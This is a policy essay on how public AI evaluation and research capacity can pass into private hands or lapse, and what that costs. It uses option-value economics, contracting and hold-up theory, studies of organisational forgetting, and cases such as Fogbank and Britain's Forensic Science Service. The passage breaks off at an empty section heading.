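# When public AI research capacity passes into private hands: what is hard to reverse and how states can keep it

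## What public AI capacity consists of and how it leaves public control

Public AI capacity is a state's ability to study and test artificial intelligence with people, data, equipment and legal rights that it controls. Its best-known use is AI evaluation, which means testing what an AI model can do, how it behaves and what harm it could enable. The capacity also includes publicly owned supercomputers, government data, national laboratories with expertise in weapons and pathogens, and publicly funded university departments that train researchers. Any of this can pass to private firms or disappear. How much that matters depends partly on how hard it would be for a later government to get the capacity back, and this differs greatly between a room of computer chips and a team that has worked together for five years.

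Most of the specialised public bodies are only a few years old. The main American one is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Canada and Singapore each have an AI safety institute, and France has INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. All five countries belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which completed its first common guidance on testing in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For computing, the United States runs a pilot National AI Research Resource for academics, and Switzerland has a national supercomputing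 centre.

AI is an unusual case because states had little research capacity to lose. A government laboratory, Los Alamos, led the development of nuclear technology, and the internet grew out of research at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Private companies, by contrast, have dominated AI since deep learning took over the field, as Egan, Michaels and Withers observe in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), and they own almost 94 percent of the AI computing power in the United States. The ideas did come largely from universities. Klyman, Bao and colleagues note in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) that academia produced more notable machine-learning models than any other sector until 2014. In 2023 industry produced 51, academia 15 and governments two. In 2025 industry produced 87 of 95 and academia one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That count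 relies on a hand-picked list, so it is better evidence of the trend than of exact totals. States responded to this shift by building small bodies, which can depend on a few experts and a single budget line.

### The parts of a capacity

An institute with a mandate may still be able to do very little. The World Internet Conference, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), assessed 24 countries from public information and found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying companies' claims. To see what else an institute needs, suppose a government wants to test whether a new model could help someone with little training break into a hospital's computers.

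Evaluating a model's safety first requires a working team. The team has to turn a safety concern into a measurable objective, choose or build the test, and fix the settings and scoring so that results can be compared across models. It then has to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called capability elicitation, because a badly prompted model looks safer than it is. The international network's guidance covers all of these steps, along with record-keeping and common debugging problems. But when a model scores poorly, somebody still has to judge whether the model is weak or the test is broken, and people get better at that mostly by making mistakes. This skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents don't fully record.

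The team also needs a way to train its successors. The loss of that training is easy to overlook because it takes years to show. An institute can have every post filled while the supply of people who could replace its staff runs out. According to Klyman and colleagues, academics who have any access to the specialised chips used for AI typically have between one and eight, and universities cannot give students practical experience of building the most advanced systems. Students who want that experience have to go to a company.

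Data is a separate part of public AI capacity. It includes test questions, records of earlier results, and the specialist knowledge needed to check a model's answers. Some of this data is useful only while it stays secret. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible about methods but would withhold sensitive test material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Publishing this material could help attackers. The questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without having the ability being tested. Other data exists only inside government, and a company cannot acquire that knowledge through hiring. Since early 2024 the AI company Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, to assess whether its models pose nuclear risks.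 Egan and colleagues say this analysis could not take place without strong government expertise.

Equipment includes computers for running tests, secure places to keep sensitive material and, for some questions, laboratories. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, though the gap narrows when an evaluator runs many copies of a model on long tasks. The Singaporean institute has written about testing whole AI systems, in which a model works with tools and other software. For these tests, evaluators have to build realistic environments for the system to act in, rather than reuse an old set of quiz questions.

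None of this is much use if the team cannot access the model. Companies own the most capable models, and evaluators most want pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before the public can use it. A state can have such access by legal right or by a company's consent. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. In the United States, leading companies voluntarily agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the government, and in September 2026 President Trump again asked them for a voluntary agreement. Companies can be slow to keep voluntary promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and on the role of outside groups, including governments, in assessing the risks. According to Egan and colleagues, Google took three weeks after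 releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 to publish a brief summary, and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

Besides access, legal rights determine who owns the data and software that a public body creates, whether a later government may use them without paying, and who may publish the body's findings.

A planned British laboratory would combine public money with privately supplied AI models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. At face value, the companies' contribution could be twice the state's. The credits may well be a good bargain, and they let the laboratory start work with models that Britain could not build for that sum. But they do not give the state control of the models, and under the definition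 above they add to what the laboratory can do without adding to public capacity.

The parts are of little use separately. Without access to new models, a skilled team ends up testing last year's, and access yields no findings if there is no team to use it. INESIA advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise to work out first which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. This is sensible advice for a small institute, but it also means that a cut to any one part leaves some questions uninvestigated, which outsiders find hard to see.

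### The routes out

Transfer is any route by which capacity leaves public control for other hands. Four routes are common, and all of them predate AI:

- A state can sell the organisation that holds the capacity, as the US government did with its uranium enrichment business in 1998.
- It can contract the work out and go on paying for it. The services company Serco ran the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, from 1995 to 2014.
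- It can keep ownership but grant one firm an exclusive licence. In 1985 the US government gave a company called EOSAT the sole right to sell images from the Landsat satellites.
- Its staff can leave for firms one at a time. Klyman and colleagues reported in 2024 that the net flow of talent from American universities to industry had doubled in recent years.

After a sale, the new owner has property rights that a later government must respect or buy out. An exclusive licence has a similar effect for as long as it runs. Under contracting out, the state may still own the buildings and the results, and it can take the work back when the contract ends, as Britain did with the National Physical Laboratory in 2015. Some of these arrangements are meant to last for decades. The United States, for example, keeps much of its weapons science in federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs),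 which outside organisations run on government money. But a state that contracts out work may also lose the people who could tell good work from bad. If no other supplier exists by then, the contractor can raise its price or lower its effort, which economists call hold-up.

When staff leave, the state usually has no contract to renegotiate and no asset to buy back. It keeps its building, budget and legal powers, but can no longer do the work.

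Lapse is the loss of capacity through closure, defunding or neglect, after which private bodies may or may not fill the gap. In 2012 the British government closed the Forensic Science Service, which examined crime-scene evidence for the police in England and Wales. In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, a body of scientific advisers, but never repealed the law that had created it. Both losses resulted from decisions, but capacity can also lapse through neglect without anyone deciding to end it.

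A lapse can therefore have the same result as a sale, even though nobody decided on a transfer. The clearest numbers are for computing, where Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that the private share of the world's AI capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. This happened without governments selling their machines. Public capacity grew about 1.8-fold a year, but private capacity grew about 2.7-fold, so the ratio of private to public rose by roughly half each year. Whether that counts as a loss depends on what the state needs the capacity for. A public laboratory with a fixed task, such as training a modest model for medical images, can do more than it could in 2019. A state that wants to repeat or check what the leading companies do has fallen further behind every year.

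CAISSI may be an example of a neglected evaluation body. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that some staff had left the centre, and that it had no permanent leader and had published no new reports on the safety of AI systems, though the government had neither closed it nor sold any part of it.

A sale has a date and a contract, so somebody can ask beforehand for a right to buy the asset back, a copy of the data or a promise of continued service. When capacity declines gradually through neglect, there is no contract in which to secure such terms. But neglect may also leave no new owner with a legal claim, so a government that notices in time can start rebuilding without asking anyone's permission.

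### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

People often call such losses irreversible, but the word has more than one meaning. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that in one sense every loss is irreversible because time runs one way, so someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. This sense is too broad to distinguish one loss from another, but a very strict sense would apply to hardly anything, since a rich and patient enough state could rebuild most institutions. Environmental researchers have not agreed on a definition either. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a systematic review, found that some authors used "irreversible" for a final end and others used it relative to a chosen scale of time or space. Of the articles that made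 substantive use of these terms, 74.7 percent did not explicitly define them.

It is more useful to treat the irreversibility of losing public capacity as a matter of degree, measured by how much money and time it would take to restore the capacity and by what no amount of money or time could restore.

The money and time needed to rebuild a capacity should be measured separately, because spending more does not always shorten the wait. A government can get computer chips within months if suppliers have stock. It can also offer high salaries, but a new team still has to learn to work together, and a doctoral student who starts today will not be an experienced evaluator for years. The rebuild cost of a capacity is the expense of restoring it plus the harm suffered while it is missing. For example, if a testing unit would cost £50 million to restore over three years, and the failures it would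 have caught do £40 million of damage a year in the meantime, the rebuild cost is £170 million, of which £120 million comes from the wait. The figures are invented, but they show how a capacity with a small budget can be expensive to lose.

The third measure concerns things that existed only once. If no satellite photographed a forest in a given summer, a later satellite cannot fill the gap. If no public evaluator tested an AI model before its release, someone may still be able to test it later if the company has kept a copy and allows it, but it is too late for any warning an early test might have given. Sunstein makes a related distinction in environmental policy between losing flexibility, which a society might pay to keep while it learns more, and losing something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species. The money and time needed to rebuild are a fair guide to lost flexibility, but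 a much poorer guide to the loss caused by a gap in a historical record.

All three measures also depend on which country has to restore the capacity. If ten people leave, a country with strong universities and a large technology industry can recruit a new evaluation team at home, and the loss may be only a minor setback. A country without them may have to hire abroad or rely on another government's results, so the same loss can be close to permanent.

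Whether private provision is good or bad is a separate question from how hard it is to reverse. A company may test models faster and better than a ministry could, yet the state may be unable to resume the work if the company stops. A public laboratory may be mediocre and cheap to replace. In 1995 the US National Science Foundation shut down its network, a backbone of the early internet, and left the traffic to commercial carriers. That transfer would be nearly impossible to undo, but hardly anyone has since wanted the government to take the job back.

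## How to value a capacity that may be needed later

A government thinking of closing a testing unit usually knows what the unit costs each year, but not whether it will ever be needed. Economists approach such decisions through option value, the value of keeping a choice open until the decision-maker knows more. The idea comes from environmental economists in the 1970s, who studied when to build on wild land that nobody could later restore.

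### Why averages undervalue an open choice

Arrow and Fisher (1974) began *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by criticizing studies of pollution damage that treated uncertain outcomes as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are not risk-averse.

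Fisher (1997) later set out the simplest form of the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A government owns wild land that it can develop now, in a second period or never. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the government learns how much the land is worth developed and how much it is worth wild. Suppose, with invented figures, that developed land will then be worth 100, and wild land will be worth either 180 or nothing, with equal odds.

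An analyst who works with averages values the wild land at 90 and developed land at 100, and so expects the government to develop in the second period even if it waits. The government would then collect 100 in that period whether or not it had built at once. Waiting therefore seems to gain nothing, and any profit from building in the first period seems enough to justify it.

But if the government waits, it can choose after it learns what the wild land is worth. If the land is worth 180, it can keep it wild, and if the land is worth nothing, it can build and get 100. These outcomes average 140, so waiting is worth 40 more than the analyst thought, and building at once is right only if the first-period profit exceeds 40.

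In symbols, let W and B be the second-period benefits of wild land and built land, and let E stand for the average over possible futures. The analyst calculated max(E[W], E[B]), the better of two averages. The correct figure is E[max(W, B)], the average of the better choice in each future. Option value is the difference:

E[max(W, B)] − max(E[W], E[B])

The value of keeping a choice open can't be negative, because picking the better option in each future never does worse than making one choice for all of them. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. Some economists call this value quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept of option value that depends on risk aversion.

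*Investment Under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applied similar reasoning to firms. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option (the right to buy a share at a fixed price), and it gives up the option when it builds. Fisher showed that the environmental and business versions of this reasoning are mathematically equivalent. Waiting has value only if the decision-maker will learn something and can still act on it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, therefore requires three conditions before an analyst adds option value to a cost-benefit calculation: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

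### A threshold for paying upkeep

The same reasoning applies to a public capacity, except that the irreversible step is closing it. Suppose a state can keep a small testing unit for an upkeep cost of m = £20 million. With probability p, the state will later need the unit, which would then be worth V = £300 million. If the state has let the unit go, rebuilding it will cost R = £200 million, and the delay will cause harm valued at D = £80 million. The full rebuild cost is R + D, or £280 million.

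If the need arises after the unit has gone, the state can rebuild at a cost of 280 or go without and lose 300. It will choose the cheaper course, so its loss is min(V, R + D), the smaller of the two amounts. If the need never arises, it loses nothing. Keeping the unit therefore pays when

p × min(V, R + D) > m

With these figures, keeping the unit is worthwhile when p × 280 exceeds 20, or when p is above about 7 percent. A state should therefore keep the unit even if there is a 90 percent chance it will never need it.

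The result changes if rebuilding is cheap. Suppose the unit does routine work and the state could hire replacements within weeks, so that R + D is only 20. Keeping the unit is then never worthwhile, since even a state certain to need it would save no more than it spent. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* shows more generally that uncertainty does not affect the timing of an investment that a firm can fully reverse.

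If the state has to pay for five years before it finds out whether it needs the unit, upkeep comes to 100 and the threshold rises to about 36 percent.

The example leaves out discounting, which means valuing future money less than present money. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, with upkeep due at the start of each year and the need arising at the end of the fifth year, the threshold rises from 36 to about 39 percent.

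Learning whether the need will arise has a much larger effect. The five-year calculation assumes that the state commits itself to paying all 100. Suppose instead that it finds out for certain after one year. It pays 20 for the first year, and the other 80 only if it will need the unit. Keeping the unit for that first year is worthwhile when p × 280 exceeds 20 + p × 80, which means p is above 10 percent. If the same early warning would give a state without a unit time to rebuild before the need arose, that state would avoid the 80 of harm from delay, and the threshold would be about 17 percent. Either way, a government that reviews the decision every year can justify keeping a unit even when it could not justify a five-year commitment.

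The value of keeping a capacity also depends on how the state learns whether it needs it. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whatever the government decided. That assumption doesn't fit a public evaluation team, whose own work may reveal that AI models are becoming more dangerous. If the government closes the team, it may also lose the people who could have warned it of the danger.

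Finally, the example assumes that a maintained unit stays fit for use, which may not be true if the team loses access to new models. If the unit has only an even chance of being able to do the job, the one-year threshold doubles to about 14 percent, and the five-year threshold rises to about 71 percent. This may be the most serious omission in a field that changes as fast as AI, because keeping a team current can cost far more than keeping it open.

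Nobody knows p precisely. Option theory has some practical support, since *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that it explained both the size and the timing of capacity investments by Canadian copper mines. But governments have no price for AI evaluation comparable to the copper price that mine owners can follow. The threshold is still useful because officials only need to judge whether p is clearly above or below 7 percent.

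### Whether option value justifies keeping everything

This method can justify keeping a unit that the state will probably never use, but it cannot justify keeping every public body. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that in a choice between full development and none, option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. If nothing the government could learn would change its decision, option value is zero. In the land example, suppose that wild land will be worth either 80 or nothing. The government will build in both cases, so it gains nothing from waiting to find out which is true.

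Advocates of a unit also can't win the argument by imagining a worse disaster. Raising V from 300 to 3,000 leaves the threshold at 7 percent, because a state that can rebuild at a cost (R) of 280 never loses more than 280. A disaster affects the threshold through D, the harm done while the state is rebuilding. If D could be 3,000, and V is at least as large as R, the threshold falls below 1 percent. The dispute should therefore be about how long rebuilding would take and what could go wrong in the meantime. If nobody could rebuild the capacity at any price, R is in effect infinite and the loss is V, so for unrepeatable records the threshold depends directly on the value of what could be learned from them.

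The other part of the objection is that public spending is itself irreversible. The OECD notes that the costs of an investment, as well as its benefits, can be impossible to recover, as with equipment that has only one use. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) treats most investment spending as unrecoverable, so a government can have good reason to delay building something.

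Fisher's account of Dixit and Pindyck uses the example of a factory that makes one widget a year forever. The factory costs 80 to build. A widget sells for 10 today, and from next year the price will be either 15 or 5 for good, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the factory's expected income is worth 110, so building now yields an expected net gain of 30. If the firm waits a year, it can build if the price rises, for a gain of 85, and do nothing if the price falls. The average gain from waiting is 42.5, which is worth about 39 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives the general rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

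This objection is correct for new facilities but applies less to keeping old ones. A state without a testing unit could build one now for 200 and maintain it for another 20, or wait and pay 280 if the need arises. Building now pays only if p exceeds about 79 percent, whereas keeping an existing unit pays at 7 percent. If p falls between those figures, the state should keep a unit it already has but not build a new one. The state can't recover money spent on upkeep either, but it can stop paying next year, whereas it may find no buyer for a purpose-built laboratory.

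A government can also keep part of a unit, such as ten experienced people out of fifty. Hanemann's 1989 results need some modification when the choice is how much to keep. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the case for preserving flexibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to give up present benefits for future ones. A state with urgent needs elsewhere may be in that position.

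### When a contract can protect quality

We have assumed so far that the state must either rebuild the unit or go without it. It could often buy the service from a private firm instead, but that choice depends on whether a contract can secure work of the same quality.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can specify in advance everything that good service requires. Whoever controls the facility decides whatever the contract leaves open. In the model, the contract doesn't cover the effort e that a manager can put into cutting costs, the effort i they can put into improving quality, or the effects of either. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), while the improvements are worth β(i) after their own costs.

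Society does best if the manager keeps working on each task until one more unit of effort brings in exactly what it costs. With a prime mark for the gain from the last unit of effort, the conditions under each arrangement are:

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2) (c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

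The term b′(e) is missing from the contractor's condition for cutting costs because the contractor keeps all the savings and bears none of the damage to quality. It therefore cuts too much. The contractor also puts too little effort into improving quality, because it can earn more from a better service only by negotiating a higher price with the government, and in the model the two split the gain equally.

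A public employee needs permission to cut costs and therefore takes the damage to quality into account, but has weak incentives to either cut costs or improve quality. The share of the gains that the government could not obtain without that employee is λ, which lies between 0 and 1. Someone who is easy to replace has a low λ and gets little reward for a good idea.

In this model, private provision therefore always costs less, but its quality can be higher or lower. Private provision is better when cost-cutting does little damage to quality, as in rubbish collection, or when there is little scope for cutting costs and public employees have weak incentives to improve the service. Public provision is better when the damage nearly cancels out the savings and either improvements matter little or public employees have almost as much reason as contractors to make them.

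Competition strengthens the case for private provision if users can judge quality and switch providers. Hart and colleagues think corruption makes politicians too willing to privatise, because firms will pay bribes for profitable contracts, while patronage makes them too willing to keep jobs in the public sector.

The main example in the 1997 paper was prisons. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10 percent cheaper, mostly because of lower labour costs. ESMOR, a private company, won a contract for an immigration detention centre in New Jersey partly by assuming low wages, and it hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic evidence on quality.

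Ambulances in Stockholm later provided a much better test. Private and public crews worked side by side, and dispatchers assigned them without regard to ownership. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, compared patients who called from the same residential block. Private crews reached patients 7 percent faster, and their contracts covered response times but not deaths. A patient who got a private ambulance was 1.4 percent more likely to die within three years, or about 420 additional deaths for each year of the service. Private crews left 32 percent more patients at home, and there were signs that the firms had saved money on the quality of their staff. The lost years of life were worth considerably more than the savings.

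Private provision does not always have this effect. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite a study by Bergman and colleagues that found lower mortality in private Swedish nursing homes than in public ones, and suggest that the results may differ because ambulance patients can't choose their provider. An earlier version of that study, *Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014), noted that privatisation might raise quality as well as endanger it. Better contracts might also help. Tyrefors leads an IFN project, *Procure Better*, which is examining whether stricter requirements in Stockholm's ambulance tenders have improved the results.

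AI evaluation has features of both kinds of service. A contract can fix the number of tests and the delivery date, but it can hardly specify how hard an evaluator must try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. An evaluator who tries less saves money and produces a more reassuring report. But tests go out of date quickly, so innovation is valuable, and private firms may be better at it. The model therefore doesn't settle whether AI evaluation as a whole should be public or private. Its case for private provision is clearest for standard tests that a second team can repeat. Hart and colleagues also favour private production of weapons, because the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. This works only if the buyer can tell whether a weapon meets them.

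### Specialised assets and hold-up

Even a contractor who does excellent work can become a problem if the state has no one else to hire. In a profile of the economist Oliver Williamson by the bank UBS, Hart illustrates this with a coal mine whose owner wants a power station next door. At first the owner can choose among many power companies. Once one of them has built its plant, the mine and the plant largely depend on each other.

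Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, calls the underlying condition asset specificity. An asset is specific if its owner can't move it to another use or another customer without losing much of its value. Equipment and locations can be specific, and so can people, who may become specialised by doing the work. The winner of a public contract gains experience that its rivals lack, so a tender that attracted many bidders at first may attract only one or two at renewal. This makes hold-up possible whenever circumstances change and the parties have to renegotiate. After the United States sold its uranium enrichment business, it came to depend on a single domestic company in this way.

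Under Williamson's theory, private provision requires generic assets. If many firms can supply a service with equipment and staff that they could equally use for other customers, the state can buy it on the open market and change supplier if dissatisfied. Rented computing power of the ordinary kind is close to generic. A team that has spent years learning to test models for nuclear risks using secret data is a specific asset, and experienced forensic scientists whose main customers are the police may be too. For specific assets, Williamson recommends long contracts with commitments that both sides have reason to honour or, in the extreme case, ownership by the buyer. He cites a count of more than 800 empirical tests by 2006, which broadly supported the theory.

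Hold-up changes the threshold for keeping the testing unit. Suppose several firms could do the unit's work for 60. A state that had closed its unit would lose 60 if the need arose, so upkeep of 20 would pay only if p exceeded a third. If all but one of the firms left the market, the survivor could charge almost 280, because the state's only alternative would be to rebuild. The threshold would drop back to about 7 percent. If the government thinks competition is equally likely to survive or disappear, its expected loss if the need arises is 170 and the threshold is about 12 percent. A public unit can be worth its upkeep even if private firms do most of the testing, because its existence limits what they can charge.

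Public ownership has costs of its own, and Williamson warns against comparing real markets with an ideal government. Under his remediableness criterion, analysts should presume that an existing arrangement is efficient unless they can describe a better one that is feasible and worth the cost of putting in place. Dagdeviren and Robertson object in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services* that Williamson's framework for public services is underdeveloped and could be used to support any form of governance.

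Their objection is especially strong when a transfer is hard to reverse. Suppose a government closes its unit when it should have kept it, and private testing then proves somewhat worse than the unit's work. If rebuilding the unit would cost 200 and bring an improvement worth 150, a later government should keep the private arrangement. The arrangement is then presumptively efficient by Williamson's criterion, even though the decision that created it was a mistake. The criterion is a reasonable guide for the later government, but it can't show that the earlier government was right to close the unit.

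## Losing working teams and unwritten skill

If a government closes a testing unit, the cost of restoring its skilled team depends on how long the members have been apart. A week after the closure, the former staff still know how to do the work, and the government could ask them to return. After ten years, it may have to train new people.

Some of the decline comes from lack of practice. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989) reviewed earlier psychology and found that people may forget almost nothing of continuous physical skills such as riding a bicycle, but a good deal of procedures such as operating a computer. Laboratory work consists largely of procedures. How much people forget depends on how much they had learned and how much time has passed. The staff also take other jobs, as AI researchers do when they move to firms, and each year fewer of them would come back if asked.

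The documents a team leaves behind can rarely replace its skill fully. People write manuals for colleagues who already know the work, and leave out whatever those colleagues would do without thinking. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes British laboratories' attempts to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. No laboratory succeeded using published articles alone, and every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with a group that already had a working laser.

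### How fast organisations forget

Economists who measure forgetting usually start from the learning curve, the tendency of a factory to need less labour per unit as it gains experience. They then allow the experience to wear away:

K_t = λK_{t−1} + q_t

Here K_t is the stock of experience in month t, q_t is that month's output, and λ is the share of earlier experience that survives each month. If λ is 1, no experience is lost. If λ is lower, a factory that stops work for n months keeps only λⁿ of its experience.

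The best-known estimates concern Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American shipyards mass-produced during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) used production records from several yards and found that a yard's total output since opening greatly overstated what it still knew, because older experience had lost most of its value. César Hidalgo, quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts the loss they found at 15 to 25 percent a month.

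*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) studies the Lockheed TriStar, an airliner with a production run of about 250. Lockheed needed more labour per aircraft after it cut production in the mid-1970s, which an ordinary learning curve could not explain. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4 percent of its experience a month.

Thompson (2007) lowered the shipyard figure in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, using original records in the US National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more labour, and an analyst who overlooks the switch will mistake the extra labour for forgetting. Hidalgo gives Thompson's revised rate as 3 to 6 percent a month, and Thompson writes that the true rate "may well be zero".

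| Study | Product | Experience lost each month | Experience left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Benkard | TriStar airliners | about 4% | about 61% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | 3–6%, possibly zero | 48–69%, possibly all |

If each doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20 percent, a common assumption for aircraft, then losing half the stock of experience raises it by 25 percent. A factory that kept 61 percent of its experience would need about 17 percent more labour per unit than before, and one that kept 3 percent would need about three times as much. A year's pause is therefore a nuisance under the later estimates but close to a fresh start under the 1990 one. The later estimates rest on better data.

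All three studies describe companies that stayed in business. When a laboratory closes, everybody leaves at once, and company totals can't separate the skill that staff forget from the skill that departing staff take with them. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two by following individual paramedics through ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Their model gives the experience of people who stay a survival rate of λ and that of people who leave a lower rate, γ. If new recruits gain useful experience as fast as veterans do, the share of forgetting due to turnover is

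(λ − γ) / (1 − γ)

Researchers found that turnover did twice as much damage as the decay of individual skills. An employer in that position gains more from persuading people to stay than from running refresher courses.

Ambulance work may be a poor guide to a research laboratory. Dispatchers send whichever crew is nearest, so an ambulance company can do little to match its best people to the hardest cases. Earlier studies of turnover had mixed results. David and Brachet also point out that old experience loses value when technology changes, so departures do less harm. A team in a fast-moving field may therefore lose less by dispersing than the ambulance figures suggest, though it would also have more to learn if it came back.

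### What the documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the argument about unwritten skill to an extreme case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who relied on judgement as well as on physics and computer programs. The programs only approximated an explosion, so designers had to judge how far a new design could safely depart from those that had worked in tests. Newcomers learned this judgement by working alongside experienced designers for years.

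MacKenzie and Spinardi also examined how the bomb spread. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies about the American plutonium bomb but did not test its own until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, but its first test came more than five years after it decided, in January 1947, to build a bomb. They concluded that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. A state that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work rather than copy it.

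Both countries succeeded within a few years, and much of that time went into producing plutonium, which a state with existing stocks would not have to repeat. The history is good evidence that documents save less time than people expect, but weaker evidence that a determined government could lose such a skill for good.

The United States later ran a similar experiment by accident. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government stopped making it in the 1980s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more to refurbish the warheads in the 2000s, it found that it had few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. In a 2009 report on the refurbishment programme, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the extra cost at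 $69 million and the delay at a year or more.

Missing records were only part of the problem. Los Alamos explained in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2009) that workers had rebuilt the old process for making Fogbank and still got a faulty product. Fogbank needed an impurity that had been present in one of the original ingredients, and modern purification removed it. The people who first made the material did not know the impurity mattered, so better manuals and long interviews with retired staff could not have preserved that knowledge. If the plant had stayed open, it would probably still have had experienced workers when the ingredient changed.

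Even so, the engineers learned to make Fogbank again. The state still owned the weapons and the laboratories, could compare new batches with old ones, and needed to make only one well-defined product. It is harder to restore a service this way when it depends on many kinds of judgement and its mistakes may stay hidden for years.

### The Forensic Science Service

Most forensic scientists in England and Wales once worked in Home Office laboratories. In 1991 the government turned these into an agency, the Forensic Science Service (FSS), which charged police forces for its work. Private companies began to compete with it, and in 2005 the agency became a government-owned company. In December 2010 ministers announced that they would close it because it was reportedly losing up to £2 million a month, and it shut in 2012.

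Many FSS staff stayed in the profession. Mark Pearse left the FSS shortly before it closed and is now a director of the forensic business of Eurofins, a multinational testing company. Des Vanhinsbergh trained at the FSS, left in 2006, and now runs Key Forensic Services, a smaller competitor founded by another former FSS employee. They told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that their companies employ about 1,000 and 235 people respectively (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). In the ambulance study's terms, the service lost its staff but the country kept a good part of their experience, at least for standard work such as DNA profiling and drug testing.

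Research fared worse. Ruth Morgan of University College London told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in the same inquiry that the old Home Office service had a research laboratory of 70 scientists, who worked "shoulder to shoulder" with colleagues on live cases. In July 2013, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee warned in *Forensic science changes could jeopardise criminal justice system* that forensic researchers found it as difficult as ever to get funding. Morgan listed few current sources. Police forces have about £2 million a year for research close to practical use, and nine academic policing centres share £4.5 million, of which forensic science gets a small part. In 2023 the national research funder offered up to £2 million but, as Morgan understood it, funded only three projects and did not spend all of it.

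Private firms have filled some of the gap. Pearse said that Eurofins had invested £50 million in buildings and equipment since 2020, and had raised the success rate for recovering DNA from fired ammunition from 4 percent to 54 percent. These are a company director's figures. A firm can sell that kind of improvement, but research on how long fibres stay on clothing, or how easily DNA passes from one person to another, earns little for the firm that funds it, even though it helps every laboratory and courtroom. Niamh Nic Daeid, a forensic scientist in Scotland, said in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) that research on transfer and persistence was still "only embryonic".

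The Forensic Archive, a public body, holds the files that the FSS left behind, while 43 police forces and a number of firms became responsible for storing newer material. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making* reports that evidence has been dispersed since the closure and that exhibits have been lost or badly stored. Prosecutions can collapse as a result, and a prisoner who wants a new test may find nothing left to examine. A later government that recruits new scientists still can't replace lost exhibits.

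### From several suppliers to one

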